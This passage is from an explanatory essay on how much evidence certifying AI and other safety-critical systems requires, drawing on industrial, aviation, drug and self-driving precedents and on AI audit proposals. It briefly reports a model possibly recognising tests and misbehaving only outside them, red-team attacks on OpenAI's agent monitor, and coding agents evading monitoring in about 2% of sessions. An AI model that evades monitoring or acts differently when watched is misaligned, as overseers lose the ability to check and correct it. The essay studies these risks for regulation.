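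In Kaur's rule, a more catastrophic failure has a larger loss ratio. This alone adds little testing, since a ratio of a million requires only three times as many trials as a ratio of 100. The harm rate adds more, because it has to be far lower for a catastrophe than for a leaked file. This is why Kaur finds current benchmarks several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic harms.

Clean test results also cannot reduce the chance that a model recognises every test and is dangerous only outside them. If that chance is 5%, and approving a dangerous model is more than 19 times as bad as rejecting a safe one, no number of clean results can justify approval.

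Expected losses also don't show how the risk of a wrong approval grows as regulators approve more systems. A regulator that accepts a 1% chance of being wrong about each system, and approves 50 of them, has a 39% chance of approving at least one unsafe system. A company can make up for a failed product with a later success, but nothing can make up for a catastrophe that makes recovery impossible. A regulator that waits can usually still approve the system next month.

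The argument has limits, because waiting can also be irreversible, as it is for a patient who dies before a drug becomes available. And if a regulator treats the loss as infinite, even a remote possibility of disaster rules out approval, including when refusal also risks disaster. To justify precaution, a regulator therefore needs a plausible account of how the catastrophe would happen and why nobody could stop it once it began. Where there is one, the regulator should set a separate bar for that harm. The same model could face a lenient limit for inaccurate summaries and a very strict one for help with biological weapons.

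### When the required number is out of reach

Suppose the law firm will tolerate one leak a year. At 10,000 conversations a day over 250 working days, that is one leak in 2.5 million conversations. With a loss ratio of 100 and even odds, the vendor would need about 23 million clean trials. If the vendor can run only 10,000 trials, the firm has three reasonable options.

The firm can refuse the designation, and should do so when the remaining risk is too high and nothing else can lower it. Such a refusal means that the vendor has not shown the assistant to be safe enough, and the firm should word it that way so that nobody reads it as a finding that the assistant is dangerous.

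The firm can narrow how the assistant is used. If only 10 of the 500 employees have access, they hold 50,000 conversations a year, and showing that the assistant meets the same limit of one leak a year takes about 460,000 trials without a leak. That is still a lot, and the assistant is no less likely to leak in any one conversation. Restricting it to documents that everyone in the firm may read would remove the harm, but also much of the benefit.

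The vendor can instead rely on other evidence, such as a verified filter that keeps confidential files away from the assistant. Under the formula, the odds have to fall by a factor of 100. At so low a harm rate, 10,000 clean conversations lower them by only about 0.2%, so almost the entire case depends on the filter. When a harm is too rare to test, Kaur wants developers to name the evidence they are using instead. Here, the vendor would report that its tests support a limit of about 3 leaks in 10,000 conversations, and that the claim of one leak a year depends on the engineers having verified the filter correctly.

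## What the levels in a tiered scheme measure

Few buyers of the law firm's assistant will want to study both the limit its tests support and the stricter limit that depends on the filter. A regulator might therefore summarize both as a tier, one level in an ordered scheme. But "level 4" could mean at least three different things.

| What the scheme ranks | What level 4 out of 4 might mean for the assistant |
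|---|---|
| Danger: how much harm the system could do | It can open every sealed file and email anyone |
| Rigour: how thoroughly somebody has checked the claims about it | Outside engineers have verified the filter's code and repeated the vendor's tests |
| Reliability: how low a harm rate the evidence supports | It leaks in at most 1 of 100,000 conversations, with 95% confidence |

A higher level is worse on a scale of danger and better on a scale of reliability. On a scale of rigour, a higher level means that the system was checked more thoroughly, though a thorough check can also confirm that a system is bad. For example, a little-tested assistant that cannot open confidential files could be at level 1 on all three scales and still be safer for those files than an assistant at level 4 on all three.

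The scales also need opposite rules for missing evidence. An untested system belongs at the bottom of a reliability scale, but a cautious regulator would place it high on a danger scale until tests showed that it could do less harm.

### Reliability levels in industrial control

IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. They apply to safety functions, such as closing a valve when a chemical reactor overheats. Engineers choose the level based on how much the function has to reduce the plant's risk. A level 4 function is more reliable than a level 1 function, but a plant that needs level 4 is also more dangerous than one that needs only level 1.

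If a function acts only occasionally, its level is a range for the chance that it fails when needed. If it acts often or continuously, its level is a range for dangerous failures per hour. Annex D of the standard, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, lists how much failure-free experience would qualify existing software for each level. These are the figures for 95% confidence:

| Level | Chance of failure per demand | Clean demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours |
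|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 30 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 300 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 3 billion |

The numbers follow from the rule of three. For 99% confidence they should all be about 50% larger, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6. But one cell in Daniels and Tudor's copy gives 460,000 hours for level 1 at 99% confidence, less than the 3 million hours for 95%. The formula gives 4.6 million hours, and Ladkin and Littlewood list the same figure for a rate of one in a million. The cell is therefore almost certainly a misprint, and a developer who relied on it would stop testing after a tenth of the required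 hours.

A larger discrepancy affects every row. Annex D's numbers are for the strict end of each range, while Ladkin and Littlewood use the lenient end, so their numbers are a tenth of Annex D's. The law firm's limit of 3 leaks in 10,000 conversations falls within the range for level 3. If each conversation counted as a demand, the 10,000 clean tests that support this limit would be more than three times what Ladkin and Littlewood require for level 3, but only a third of what Annex D requires.

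Both calculations are correct. A tester needs 30 clean demands to show that a function is no worse than the lenient end of level 1, and 300 to show that it is no worse than the strict end. But requiring 300 will reject nearly every function in the middle of the range. A function that fails 3% of the time has about a 40% chance of passing 30 demands and a 0.01% chance of passing 300. Anyone who publishes a level should therefore state which end of the range the evidence supports.

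The upper levels require a great deal of operating experience under either calculation. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* gives the example of 10,000 devices running for a year, which is nearly 100 million hours. By Annex D's figures, that fleet would reach level 3 after about three and a half years without a dangerous failure, and level 4 after 34 years.

Total hours can also mislead. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants level 3 for an operating system and has detailed logs of about 100 million failure-free hours. They object that one trial of an operating system lasts from start-up to shutdown, and that its input is everything the system receives in between, including the order and timing. Any such sequence is very unlikely to have occurred twice, so the client would struggle to show that future inputs will resemble past ones. The starting state can also vary.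 The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up as a source of random numbers, so one run can affect the next.

In practice, a safety integrity level on new software often reflects how engineers developed it more than how rarely it fails. The standard recommends development methods for each level and offers guidance for existing software in Annex D. It does not require developers to demonstrate the reliability of the software in a safety function. Ladkin and Littlewood thought such a demonstration should be routine, but in 2015 they knew of very few adequate ones.

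### Rigour in aviation and computer security

The aviation software standard DO-178C has five levels, based on the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft. The worse the effect, the more development and verification objectives the software must meet.

| Level | Worst consequence | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition that can change a decision |
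| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose an aircraft has panels that slow it after landing, and a program raises them if the wheels are on the ground and either the throttle is idle or the pilot has pulled a lever. At level C, one test in which the panels rise can be enough to run the statement that raises them. Level B also requires a test in which they stay down. At level A, the tests have to show that the wheels, the throttle and the lever can each change the outcome on their own, which takes at least four of the eight possible combinations. At the higher levels, someone other than the developer also has to check more of the work.

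These tests can expose a condition that the programmer forgot or reversed, but they don't measure how often a pilot will meet each combination. DO-178C therefore warns that working to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". Engineers calculating an aircraft's overall risk cannot use the levels as they would use hardware failure rates. The tests also check the program against its requirements, so they cannot show that raising the panels under those conditions is a good idea.

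Level A means both that a failure of the software could do serious harm and that the software was developed rigorously. A passenger should want the flight controls to be level A, but would be no safer if the reading lights were level A too.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, keep rigour more separate from danger. Their seven evaluation assurance levels rank how thoroughly evaluators checked a product against its security target, a document in which the vendor lists the product's security functions, the threats they should resist and the assumptions about how people will use it. At level 1, evaluators test whether the security functions work as described. Level 4 adds a methodical review of the design, and level 7 requires formal verification, which uses mathematical arguments to show that the design satisfies the security requirements.

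A level 6 product is not necessarily more secure than a level 4 product, because the claims evaluated for it may be narrower. Windows 2000 received level 4 in 2002, under a profile that assumed non-hostile, well-managed users who would make only casual attempts to get past its protections. Microsoft kept fixing serious security flaws in it for years. These flaws were consistent with the certificate, but they would have surprised a buyer who took level 4 to mean that the product could withstand determined attackers.

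An AI vendor could do the same thing. If the vendor assumed in the security target for the law firm's assistant that employees never try to trick it, an evaluator could examine every line of the filter and award a high level without testing the attack the firm fears most.

### The case for each kind of level

Most users want to know how often a system fails, and only a reliability level gives that information. If a level stands for a specific harm rate, experience can also prove it wrong. A developer who promises fewer than one leak in 10,000 conversations has to explain 50 leaks in the first 10,000. However, nobody can test for the highest levels before a product goes on sale, so people are tempted to award them on other grounds while still claiming the same harm rate.

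Developers can finish the work that a rigour level requires before anyone uses the product, and auditors can check that they did. The work also finds faults, whereas a long failure-free run only puts an upper limit on how common they can be. But there is no measured link between the work and the harm it prevents. Regulators could compare how often software at each level fails in service, but that would not isolate the effect of the work, because engineers also protect the most critical functions with backups and simpler designs.

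Danger levels are most useful for deciding how much evidence to require, because a system that could do more damage usually has to meet a stricter limit. A developer can often judge the danger early, from what a system can do and what it can reach, but a danger level isn't evidence that the protections work.

A designation for the law firm's assistant should therefore report all three separately. It could say that the assistant can open sealed files, that outside engineers have verified its filter, and that 10,000 tests without a leak support an upper limit of 3 leaks per 10,000 conversations. If the regulator averaged these into one level, a vendor could offset a weak test record by commissioning a longer code review.

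### Danger levels for AI models

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels, introduced in 2023, on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for work with microbes. Originally, ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program, and ASL-3 was for models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. From October 2024 the labels referred to sets of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined which set a model needed. "ASL-3" could therefore mean either that a model was dangerous or that it was well protected. Biosafety levels have the same ambiguity, since a level 4 laboratory handles the most dangerous microbes and has the strictest containment.

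In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them, though it had not established that the model had done so. Raising the level when evidence is missing is sensible, but the label alone did not show whether Anthropic had found a dangerous ability or had failed to show that there was none.

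Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now sets out its main judgements in periodic risk reports that assess each risk separately. METR has published separate reviews of two sections of the August report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings and on automated research. The ratings in Anthropic's reports, such as "low" for Mythos 5.2, take safeguards into account, so they are not measures of capability. On a scale of capability, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 would be at the same level despite their different safeguards.

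OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two capability thresholds in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "High" model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a "Critical" one also needs them during development.

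*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a US proposal from November 2026, would have government bodies choose the levels instead of the companies. The standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners inside the companies would then check whether the safeguards match each model's level.

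The proposal does not define the levels, and its two precedents are numbered in opposite orders. The Energy Department puts the nuclear facilities that could do the most damage in hazard category 1, while biosafety level 1 is for the least dangerous microbes. The agencies would have to choose an order and state whether they are rating a model before or after its safeguards are applied.

The designers of a hazard scale would have to decide what evidence could keep a model at a low level. Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability takes many failed attempts to elicit it, so a scale that doesn't require a set number of attempts could reward developers for testing less. An independent examiner could counter this by placing a model at the higher level until the developer has done enough tests.

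### Assurance levels for AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits of AI companies by their rigour and so by how much confidence they can justify. An audit at the highest level could conclude that a company is reckless, and people would have good reason to believe it.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
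|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information the company provides | Mainly whether claims about a particular system hold up | The best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer company statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | A near-term goal for leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, across all relevant systems and processes | The same, with less room for error or concealment | Not yet feasible |
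| AAL-4 | Evidence that holds up even if the company tries to mislead | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

At higher levels, auditors need deeper access to the models' internals, the training process, the staff, and records of the company's computing use and decisions. An auditor could use the computing records, for example, to find out that a company had run a safety test ten times and submitted only the best result. To rule out deception, the auditor would also need to know that the records were complete, which helps explain why AAL-4 is so far from current practice.

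Even a longer audit can go out of date, because AI companies change their systems constantly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each audit to list its assumptions, and its findings to lapse when an important assumption no longer holds. Auditors would periodically review matters that change slowly, such as governance, carry out extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and automatically monitor whatever changes daily. An assurance level should therefore come with a date and a list of changes that would end it.

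The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which know this work well and would gain from more demand for it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits could become box-ticking and propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. They also want to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, since that would be another way to repeat an assessment until they passed.

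*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), another proposal from the same month, rates the system instead of the audit. Assessors interview everyone from managers to users and examine documents, data and test results. They then use a grid of best practices to rate each stage of the system's life, from the decision to build it through monitoring in use. The system as a whole gets the rating of its weakest stage.

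The weakest-stage rule prevents a developer from hiding a serious gap behind good work elsewhere. If the law firm's assistant scored 4 for data, design, testing and training, but 1 for monitoring, its average would be 3.4. The rule gives it a 1, which is appropriate if nobody would notice a leak. But an assistant that scores 1 at every stage also gets a 1, so buyers need the separate ratings as well. The rule is also sensitive to assessors' mistakes. If assessors wrongly marked down a good stage 10% of the time, independently at each of eight stages, a system that was good throughout would lose its top rating 57% of the time.

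The team tried the method on a tool that labels business documents at a large private firm and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They found problems specific to each tool and interviewed six experts for their views. This is early evidence that the method is usable, but it doesn't show that highly rated systems cause less harm. Supporters of DO-178C can cite decades of flights, while the researchers rely on the premise that better processes lead to better behaviour, and say that proving it would require long-term studies in several fields.

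### What access evaluators gained in 2026

In January 2026, the best audits were at AAL-1. The first signs of deeper audits came soon afterwards, in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. Over a four-week window, METR assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside the companies, which is a broader subject than the safety of one product.

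Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued in September that outside evaluators needed the same access as employees. Evaluators had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo says such tests could not have caught a recent incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models a company uses internally, and many depend as much on the company's monitoring and response to warnings as on the model.

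Anthropic granted access of this kind to METR on October 15. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require METR to remove sensitive information. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, though its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

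OpenAI followed in November. In "Our first phase of embedded assessments", it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. A month earlier, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee had finished three weeks of attacks on the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. A test like that doesn't depend on the company's description of its monitoring. METR reported that the two had found several new weaknesses.

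METR's access at Anthropic most resembles AAL-2, because its staff can see non-public evidence directly and examine how the company works. Its published assessments cover a narrower range of risks than Brundage and colleagues want from the whole system of audits, which would include information security and harm to users. METR works under an agreement with the company and lacks the legal powers that the proposed federal examiners would have. The arrangement doesn't allow METR to rule out deception, so it falls well short of AAL-4. OpenAI's agreements may also reach AAL-2, depending on the scope of each.

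The public, however, can check less of this evidence than the level suggests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so that it would not help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the removals mattered. In the spring report, METR had said that no missing information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

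Deeper access gave METR better evidence, but its readers saw a smaller share of it. METR says much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together, so another expert who read only the published version could not tell whether METR had chosen the best interpretation. Anyone assigning an assurance level to such an audit should therefore state separately how much the auditor saw and how much of that others can examine.

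## Approval that widens as experience accumulates

A regulator who doesn't yet have enough evidence to give a system a high safety level can still permit some use of it. Under staged approval, permission starts narrow and widens as experience accumulates. For example, the law firm could give its assistant to ten employees for a month before offering it to all 500. The first stage limits the harm an unsafe assistant could do and produces evidence for the next stage. Regulators in aviation and medicine have worked this way for decades, and they publish how much experience they require.

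### Longer routes for twin-engine airliners

If a twin-engine airliner loses an engine over the ocean, it has to fly to an airport on the remaining engine. American rules therefore kept such aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made an exception. The FAA allowed the first 75-minute flights in 1977, over the Caribbean, and raised the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988 (FAA, 2007). These flights are called ETOPS, which now stands for extended operations.

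Both the aircraft and the airline have to qualify. Under the FAA's guidance, an airline normally needed a year's experience with a particular combination of aircraft and engine before flying 120-minute routes, and another year on those routes before flying 180-minute ones.

For the aircraft, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* requires the world fleet with the same airplane-engine combination to accumulate at least 250,000 engine-hours. The fleet's rate of in-flight engine shutdowns over the past 12 months must also be within a limit. The last column of the table shows how many shutdowns to expect in 250,000 engine-hours at that limit.

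| Longest diversion | Permitted shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Expected shutdowns in 250,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12.5 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 5 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 2.5 |

The FAA can accept fewer hours if other evidence compensates, and it can approve a different rate. A manufacturer whose rate is between 0.02 and 0.05 can be approved for 120 minutes, but has to list repairs that would bring the rate down to 0.02.

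The gate is less strict than it looks because it uses the observed rate, not an upper confidence bound. Five shutdowns in 250,000 hours exactly meet the 180-minute limit of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, but the 95% upper bound is 0.042, about twice the limit. A fleet with a true rate of 0.03 per 1,000 hours would have a 24% chance of five or fewer shutdowns in that time, and so of passing. The FAA can tolerate this because it keeps counting shutdowns after approval.

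### Why the gate counts shutdowns instead of crashes

At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, a twin-engine aircraft loses one engine about once in 25,000 flight hours. If it then flies for three hours on the other engine, that engine has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of failing too. If the two failures are independent, an aircraft on such routes loses both engines about once in 400 million flight hours. Showing that rate directly would take about 1.25 billion flight hours without a double failure, by the rule of three. The gate requires only 250,000 engine-hours, or 125,000 flight hours for a twin.

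An engine shutdown is a precursor event, which is more common than the harm and often comes before it. Counting precursors saves much testing, but somebody has to justify the link between the precursor and the harm. Here the link is the assumption that the engines fail independently, but a single cause can stop both. The FAA describes two twin-engine airliners that ran out of fuel and landed without power. One took off with too little fuel in 1983, and the other had a leak in 2001 that its crew did not know about. A low rate of mechanical shutdowns would not have predicted either event, so the 2007 rule also requires a low-fuel alert while the aircraft still has enough fuel to complete a diversion.

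The law firm could use a precursor too. Suppose its assistant sometimes retrieves a file that the employee may not see, and a separate filter checks each answer before it reaches the employee. If the assistant does this in at most 3 of 100 conversations, and the filter misses at most 1 in 100 of the resulting leaks, then at most 3 in 10,000 conversations leak. Supporting both limits takes about 490 clean trials if the firm splits the permitted error between them, while testing the overall leak rate directly takes about 10,000. But if somebody has labelled a confidential file as public, the assistant and the filter could both fail on the same file.

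### Approval without service experience

Boeing wanted its 777 to fly 180-minute routes from its first day in service, before the fleet had accumulated any hours. In 1994, the FAA set special conditions that replaced the missing experience with five elements:

- a design intended to prevent engine shutdowns;
- corrections for problems on earlier aircraft;
- extra tests, including 3,000 simulated flights for an engine on the ground and 1,000 real flights for an aircraft with each engine type;
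- a check that failures in testing were no worse than approved aircraft would have;
- a system for reporting and fixing problems, which continued after approval.

The FAA considered none of these sufficient alone. It approved the first version in May 1995 and reviewed the results in the Federal Register (2003). None of the three engine types had a shutdown in its first year of service, and their 12-month shutdown rates later peaked at 0.016 to 0.021. But significant design problems appeared on all three after approval. Some caused only a diversion or an aborted take-off, but could have shut down an engine in other circumstances.

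The manufacturers could have found most of the early problems before approval. When they took the engines apart after the ground test, they recorded parts in the same condition as those that later failed in service. They classed these findings as minor, so nobody investigated how they might develop. The FAA kept the ground test but began requiring a complete inspection afterwards, with an analysis of anything abnormal.

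The FAA dropped the 1,000-flight test because one aircraft could not fly enough to measure such a low shutdown rate. Only 91 of the 1,000 flights had lasted two hours or more, although ETOPS flights are long. In the replacement test, one or more aircraft fly long routes to varied airports, divert on one engine and take off after standing in humid weather. The FAA described this as a change from demonstrating reliability to demonstrating capability. The new test shows that the aircraft can cope with a difficult diversion, but its failure rate must be estimated from other evidence.

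The next generation of Boeing's 737 showed that a short clean record is weak evidence of reliability. Boeing followed much of the 777 programme but left out the 1,000-flight test, and the FAA agreed to consider approval after 15,000 engine-hours in service. The fleet reached that total in April 1998 without an engine shutdown. The first shutdown came on May 9, and by the end of July there had been six. The shutdown rate peaked at 0.085, above the limit of 0.05 for 120-minute approval.

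By the rule of three, 15,000 hours without an event support an upper bound of 0.2 events per 1,000 hours, four times the limit. A fleet with a true rate of 0.085 per 1,000 hours would have a 28% chance of such a record. The FAA was still assessing the aircraft at that point and approved it about a year after entry into service, when the fleet had accumulated more than 300,000 hours and its rate was 0.020 per 1,000 hours.

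The six shutdowns had three underlying causes, and the manufacturers worked quickly to correct each one. But the fleet was accumulating hours so fast that new problems appeared before engineers could fix the known ones. The FAA concluded that a manufacturer may find it cheaper to wait for the service record when an aircraft is entering service in large numbers. Current regulations allow early approval, approval based on the service record, or a combination that requires 15,000 engine-hours and most of the early-approval programme.

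### What drug trials leave for later

The European Medicines Agency's *Note for Guidance on Population Exposure* (1995), better known as ICH E1, covers drugs for long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening. It calls for about 1,500 people to take the drug before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. The table shows what a regulator can rule out with these numbers.

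| People taking the drug | Upper bound if nobody suffers the harm | Chance of seeing no case of a harm that affects 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 for any period | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 600 for six months | 0.5% | 5% |
| 300 for six months | 1% | 22% |
| 100 for a year | 3% | 61% |

A harm that affects 3% of patients within a year could therefore narrowly escape notice if it takes most of that year to develop. The European Medicines Agency accepts this partly because most side effects first appear within a few months, and it concedes that the figure of 100 patients is largely a judgement. It asks for more patients when animal studies or similar drugs suggest a late harm, or when the benefit is small. It does not expect trials to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients, and leaves those to monitoring after approval.

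*Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) examined 200 medicines that the EU approved between 2000 and 2010. Half of the standard medicines, which exclude those for rare diseases, had been tested on 1,708 people or fewer. About 80% of the medicines for long-term use met the guideline's numbers.

By November 2011, six of the 200 drugs had lost their approval through suspension or withdrawal. That 3% is a minimum, because the newest drugs had been on sale for only about a year and the count excludes drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings or restrictions. The six had typically been tested on slightly more people than the others, though the difference could easily be due to chance. With so few withdrawals, the comparison can't show whether larger trials would have prevented them.

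Some harms are hard to find even in large trials because they are common among people who do not take the drug. A 2007 analysis linked the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to heart attacks, which affected about 36 in 10,000 patients in the comparison group. The drug appeared to raise the odds by 43%, or about 15 extra heart attacks per 10,000 patients. Among 1,500 patients, that would be about two more than the five expected without the drug. Duijnhoven and colleagues calculate that a trial would need about 60,000 people to detect the increase reliably. The 2007 analysis contributed to restrictions in the United States and led the EU to suspend the drug's approval.

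They consider trials of that size impractical before approval but want at least 1,000 people to take a long-term drug for an extended period. If 1,000 people took it for a year and none suffered a particular harm, the upper bound on that harm's rate would fall from 3% to 0.3%.

### How quickly permission can widen

The aviation and drug gates set a required amount of experience, but not how quickly use can grow after that. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates this for self-driving vehicles. Nobody can show in advance that a car's lifetime risk is low enough, so the paper calculates how much longer the car can operate before the chance of a mishap exceeds an accepted level. This period is called the confidence horizon.

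The assessor states one prior belief, the probability *P* that the system has no dangerous faults. As in other forms of conservative Bayesian inference, the method assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose a faulty system would have had a chance *x* of operating this long without a mishap. If the horizon is *k* times as long as the operation so far, the chance of reaching it without a mishap is:

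(*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*^(*k*+1)) / (*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*)

The method uses the *x* that makes the chance of no mishap lowest. A very dangerous system would probably have failed already, and a nearly perfect one will probably keep working, so the worst case lies between them. If *P* is 92% and *k* is 5, the worst *x* is about 0.69 and the chance of no mishap is 95%. One clean year therefore justifies five more years at the same scale.

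A growing fleet uses up the same amount of operation sooner. When a company adds vehicles at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time. Reaching six times today's total then takes √6, or 2.45, times as long, so one clean year justifies only 1.45 more years of operation.

| Prior confidence that there are no dangerous faults | Horizon after one clean year, constant fleet | Horizon after one clean year, steadily growing fleet |
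|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 years | 0.1 years |
| 82% | 1 year | 0.4 years |
| 90% | 3 years | 1 year |
| 92% | 5 years | 1.45 years |
| 95% | 100 years | 9 years |

All the figures are for a 95% chance of no mishap. The last row is so high because the assessor was 95% confident before the vehicles started operating.

In one of the paper's examples, a company runs five vehicles in a controlled setting, such as a mine, for 24 months without a mishap. With 92% prior confidence, those 120 vehicle-months justify another 600, which would last five vehicles ten years. If the company instead adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet accumulates 5*m* + 5*m*² vehicle-months in *m* more months, reaching 600 after about ten and a half months. If it adds only three vehicles a month for the first year, and ten a month after that, the horizon (the time until the fleet uses up its justified operation) stays above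 15 months. Under either plan, the horizon lengthens again later if no mishap occurs.

The calculation assumes the system does not change and future conditions resemble past ones. It no longer applies after a single mishap, because the assessor then knows the system has a dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues think it could cover the whole life of simple vehicles in controlled places, but only the early operation of cars on public roads, where even an acceptable car will eventually have an accident.

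### What Waymo's record establishes

Waymo opens its driverless taxi service one city at a time. It first carries employees, then people from an interest list, then anyone. In Houston, according to Waymo, the second stage ran from February to August 2026 and included more than 100,000 riders. A new vehicle also starts at an earlier stage. When Waymo began using its software in a Hyundai model this summer, it put a specialist in each car. In its announcements for Houston and Dallas, Waymo gives the number of riders, but no mileage or crash rate the service had to reach before opening to everyone.

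By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table shows approximate crash counts, calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo published. The figures for human drivers are for the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
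| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment | 437 | 80 | 82% |

The evidence on injuries is strong. The 95% interval for a count of three is about 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 is 85% below the human figure. The reduction in injury crashes varies from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, so results from one city predict results in another only roughly. The comparison also excludes freeways, so it does not support extending the service to them.

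Waymo's record provides much less evidence about deaths. Waymo does not report them separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Even with no deaths, its mileage would fall just short of the 275 million miles that the classical calculation requires. Serious injuries can serve as a precursor for estimating deaths. If the same share of serious crashes were fatal for Waymo as for human drivers, deaths would also be about 95% lower. That is plausible, but a rare software fault could cause crashes much deadlier than usual.

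Waymo also combines the results of many software releases. It argues that splitting the results by release would leave too few miles for reliable comparisons, and that recent driving makes up most of the total. The combined record is good evidence that Waymo's way of developing and checking software has worked. The company relies on a separate safety case for a new release.

Outsiders would find it hard to check whether this performance lasts as the industry grows. IIHS had to clear the federal reports of duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judge which of the remaining crashes a person would have reported to the police. Its president warned that the current system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

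### Widening access to AI models

The law firm could calculate its own confidence horizon. If ten employees each hold 20 conversations a day for 30 days, they produce 6,000 conversations. Suppose there are no leaks, and engineers had verified the filter beforehand, which made the firm 92% confident that the assistant could not leak. The firm can then allow another 30,000 conversations at a 5% risk of a leak. The ten employees would take 150 days to hold that many, but all 500 would take only three. After those three days without a leak, the horizon would be another 18 days.

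For a large public service, the same calculation justifies only a very short period of use. A pilot with a million clean conversations would justify five million more, which a service with a billion conversations a day handles in about seven minutes. To cover the first full day, the developer would need 200 million clean pilot conversations. A developer that opens a model to everyone at once therefore gives up most of the protection of a staged release.

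People also need time to notice harm. If leaks typically take a month to discover, the past month's conversations can't yet be counted as free of leaks. Over several months, the 737 fleet grew faster than its engineers could fix known faults, and an AI service can grow much more quickly than the fleet did.

If the developer retrains the model every month and cannot show that each version is at least as safe as the last, the horizon restarts each time.

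Experience with a restricted model may also be a poor guide to wider release, because the first users may not resemble later ones. Limiting Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations reduces the chance of misuse, and those organisations may find faults. But years of use without incident by hospitals and security companies would provide little evidence of what criminals would do with it, because opening it to the public would bring new kinds of use as well as more use.

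OpenAI has proposed safety checks at successive capability thresholds, which would apply the stages to developing models rather than to granting access. This could stop a developer from building a more dangerous model before it can control its current one. But without a stated threshold and required amount of evidence, nobody can calculate how often an unsafe model would pass, although a comparable calculation is possible for ETOPS.

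Staged approval is least suitable where the first failure could be catastrophic, because a small pilot does not keep that harm small. Stopping a deployment may also be impossible. For example, a developer cannot recall copies of a model once it has published the weights.

For such harms, a regulator could still count precursors. Zhang found that coding agents evaded monitoring in about 2% of 8,600 sessions, or roughly 170 cases, which is enough to measure whether a new version does better. But the link between precursors and catastrophe is far weaker here than for aircraft engines. Nobody knows how often evasion would lead to disaster, and the count could fall because agents have become better at hiding it. A regulator would therefore have good reason to halt a wider release if the count rose, but could not conclude from a lower count that the risk of catastrophe is acceptable.

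### Demotion and expiry

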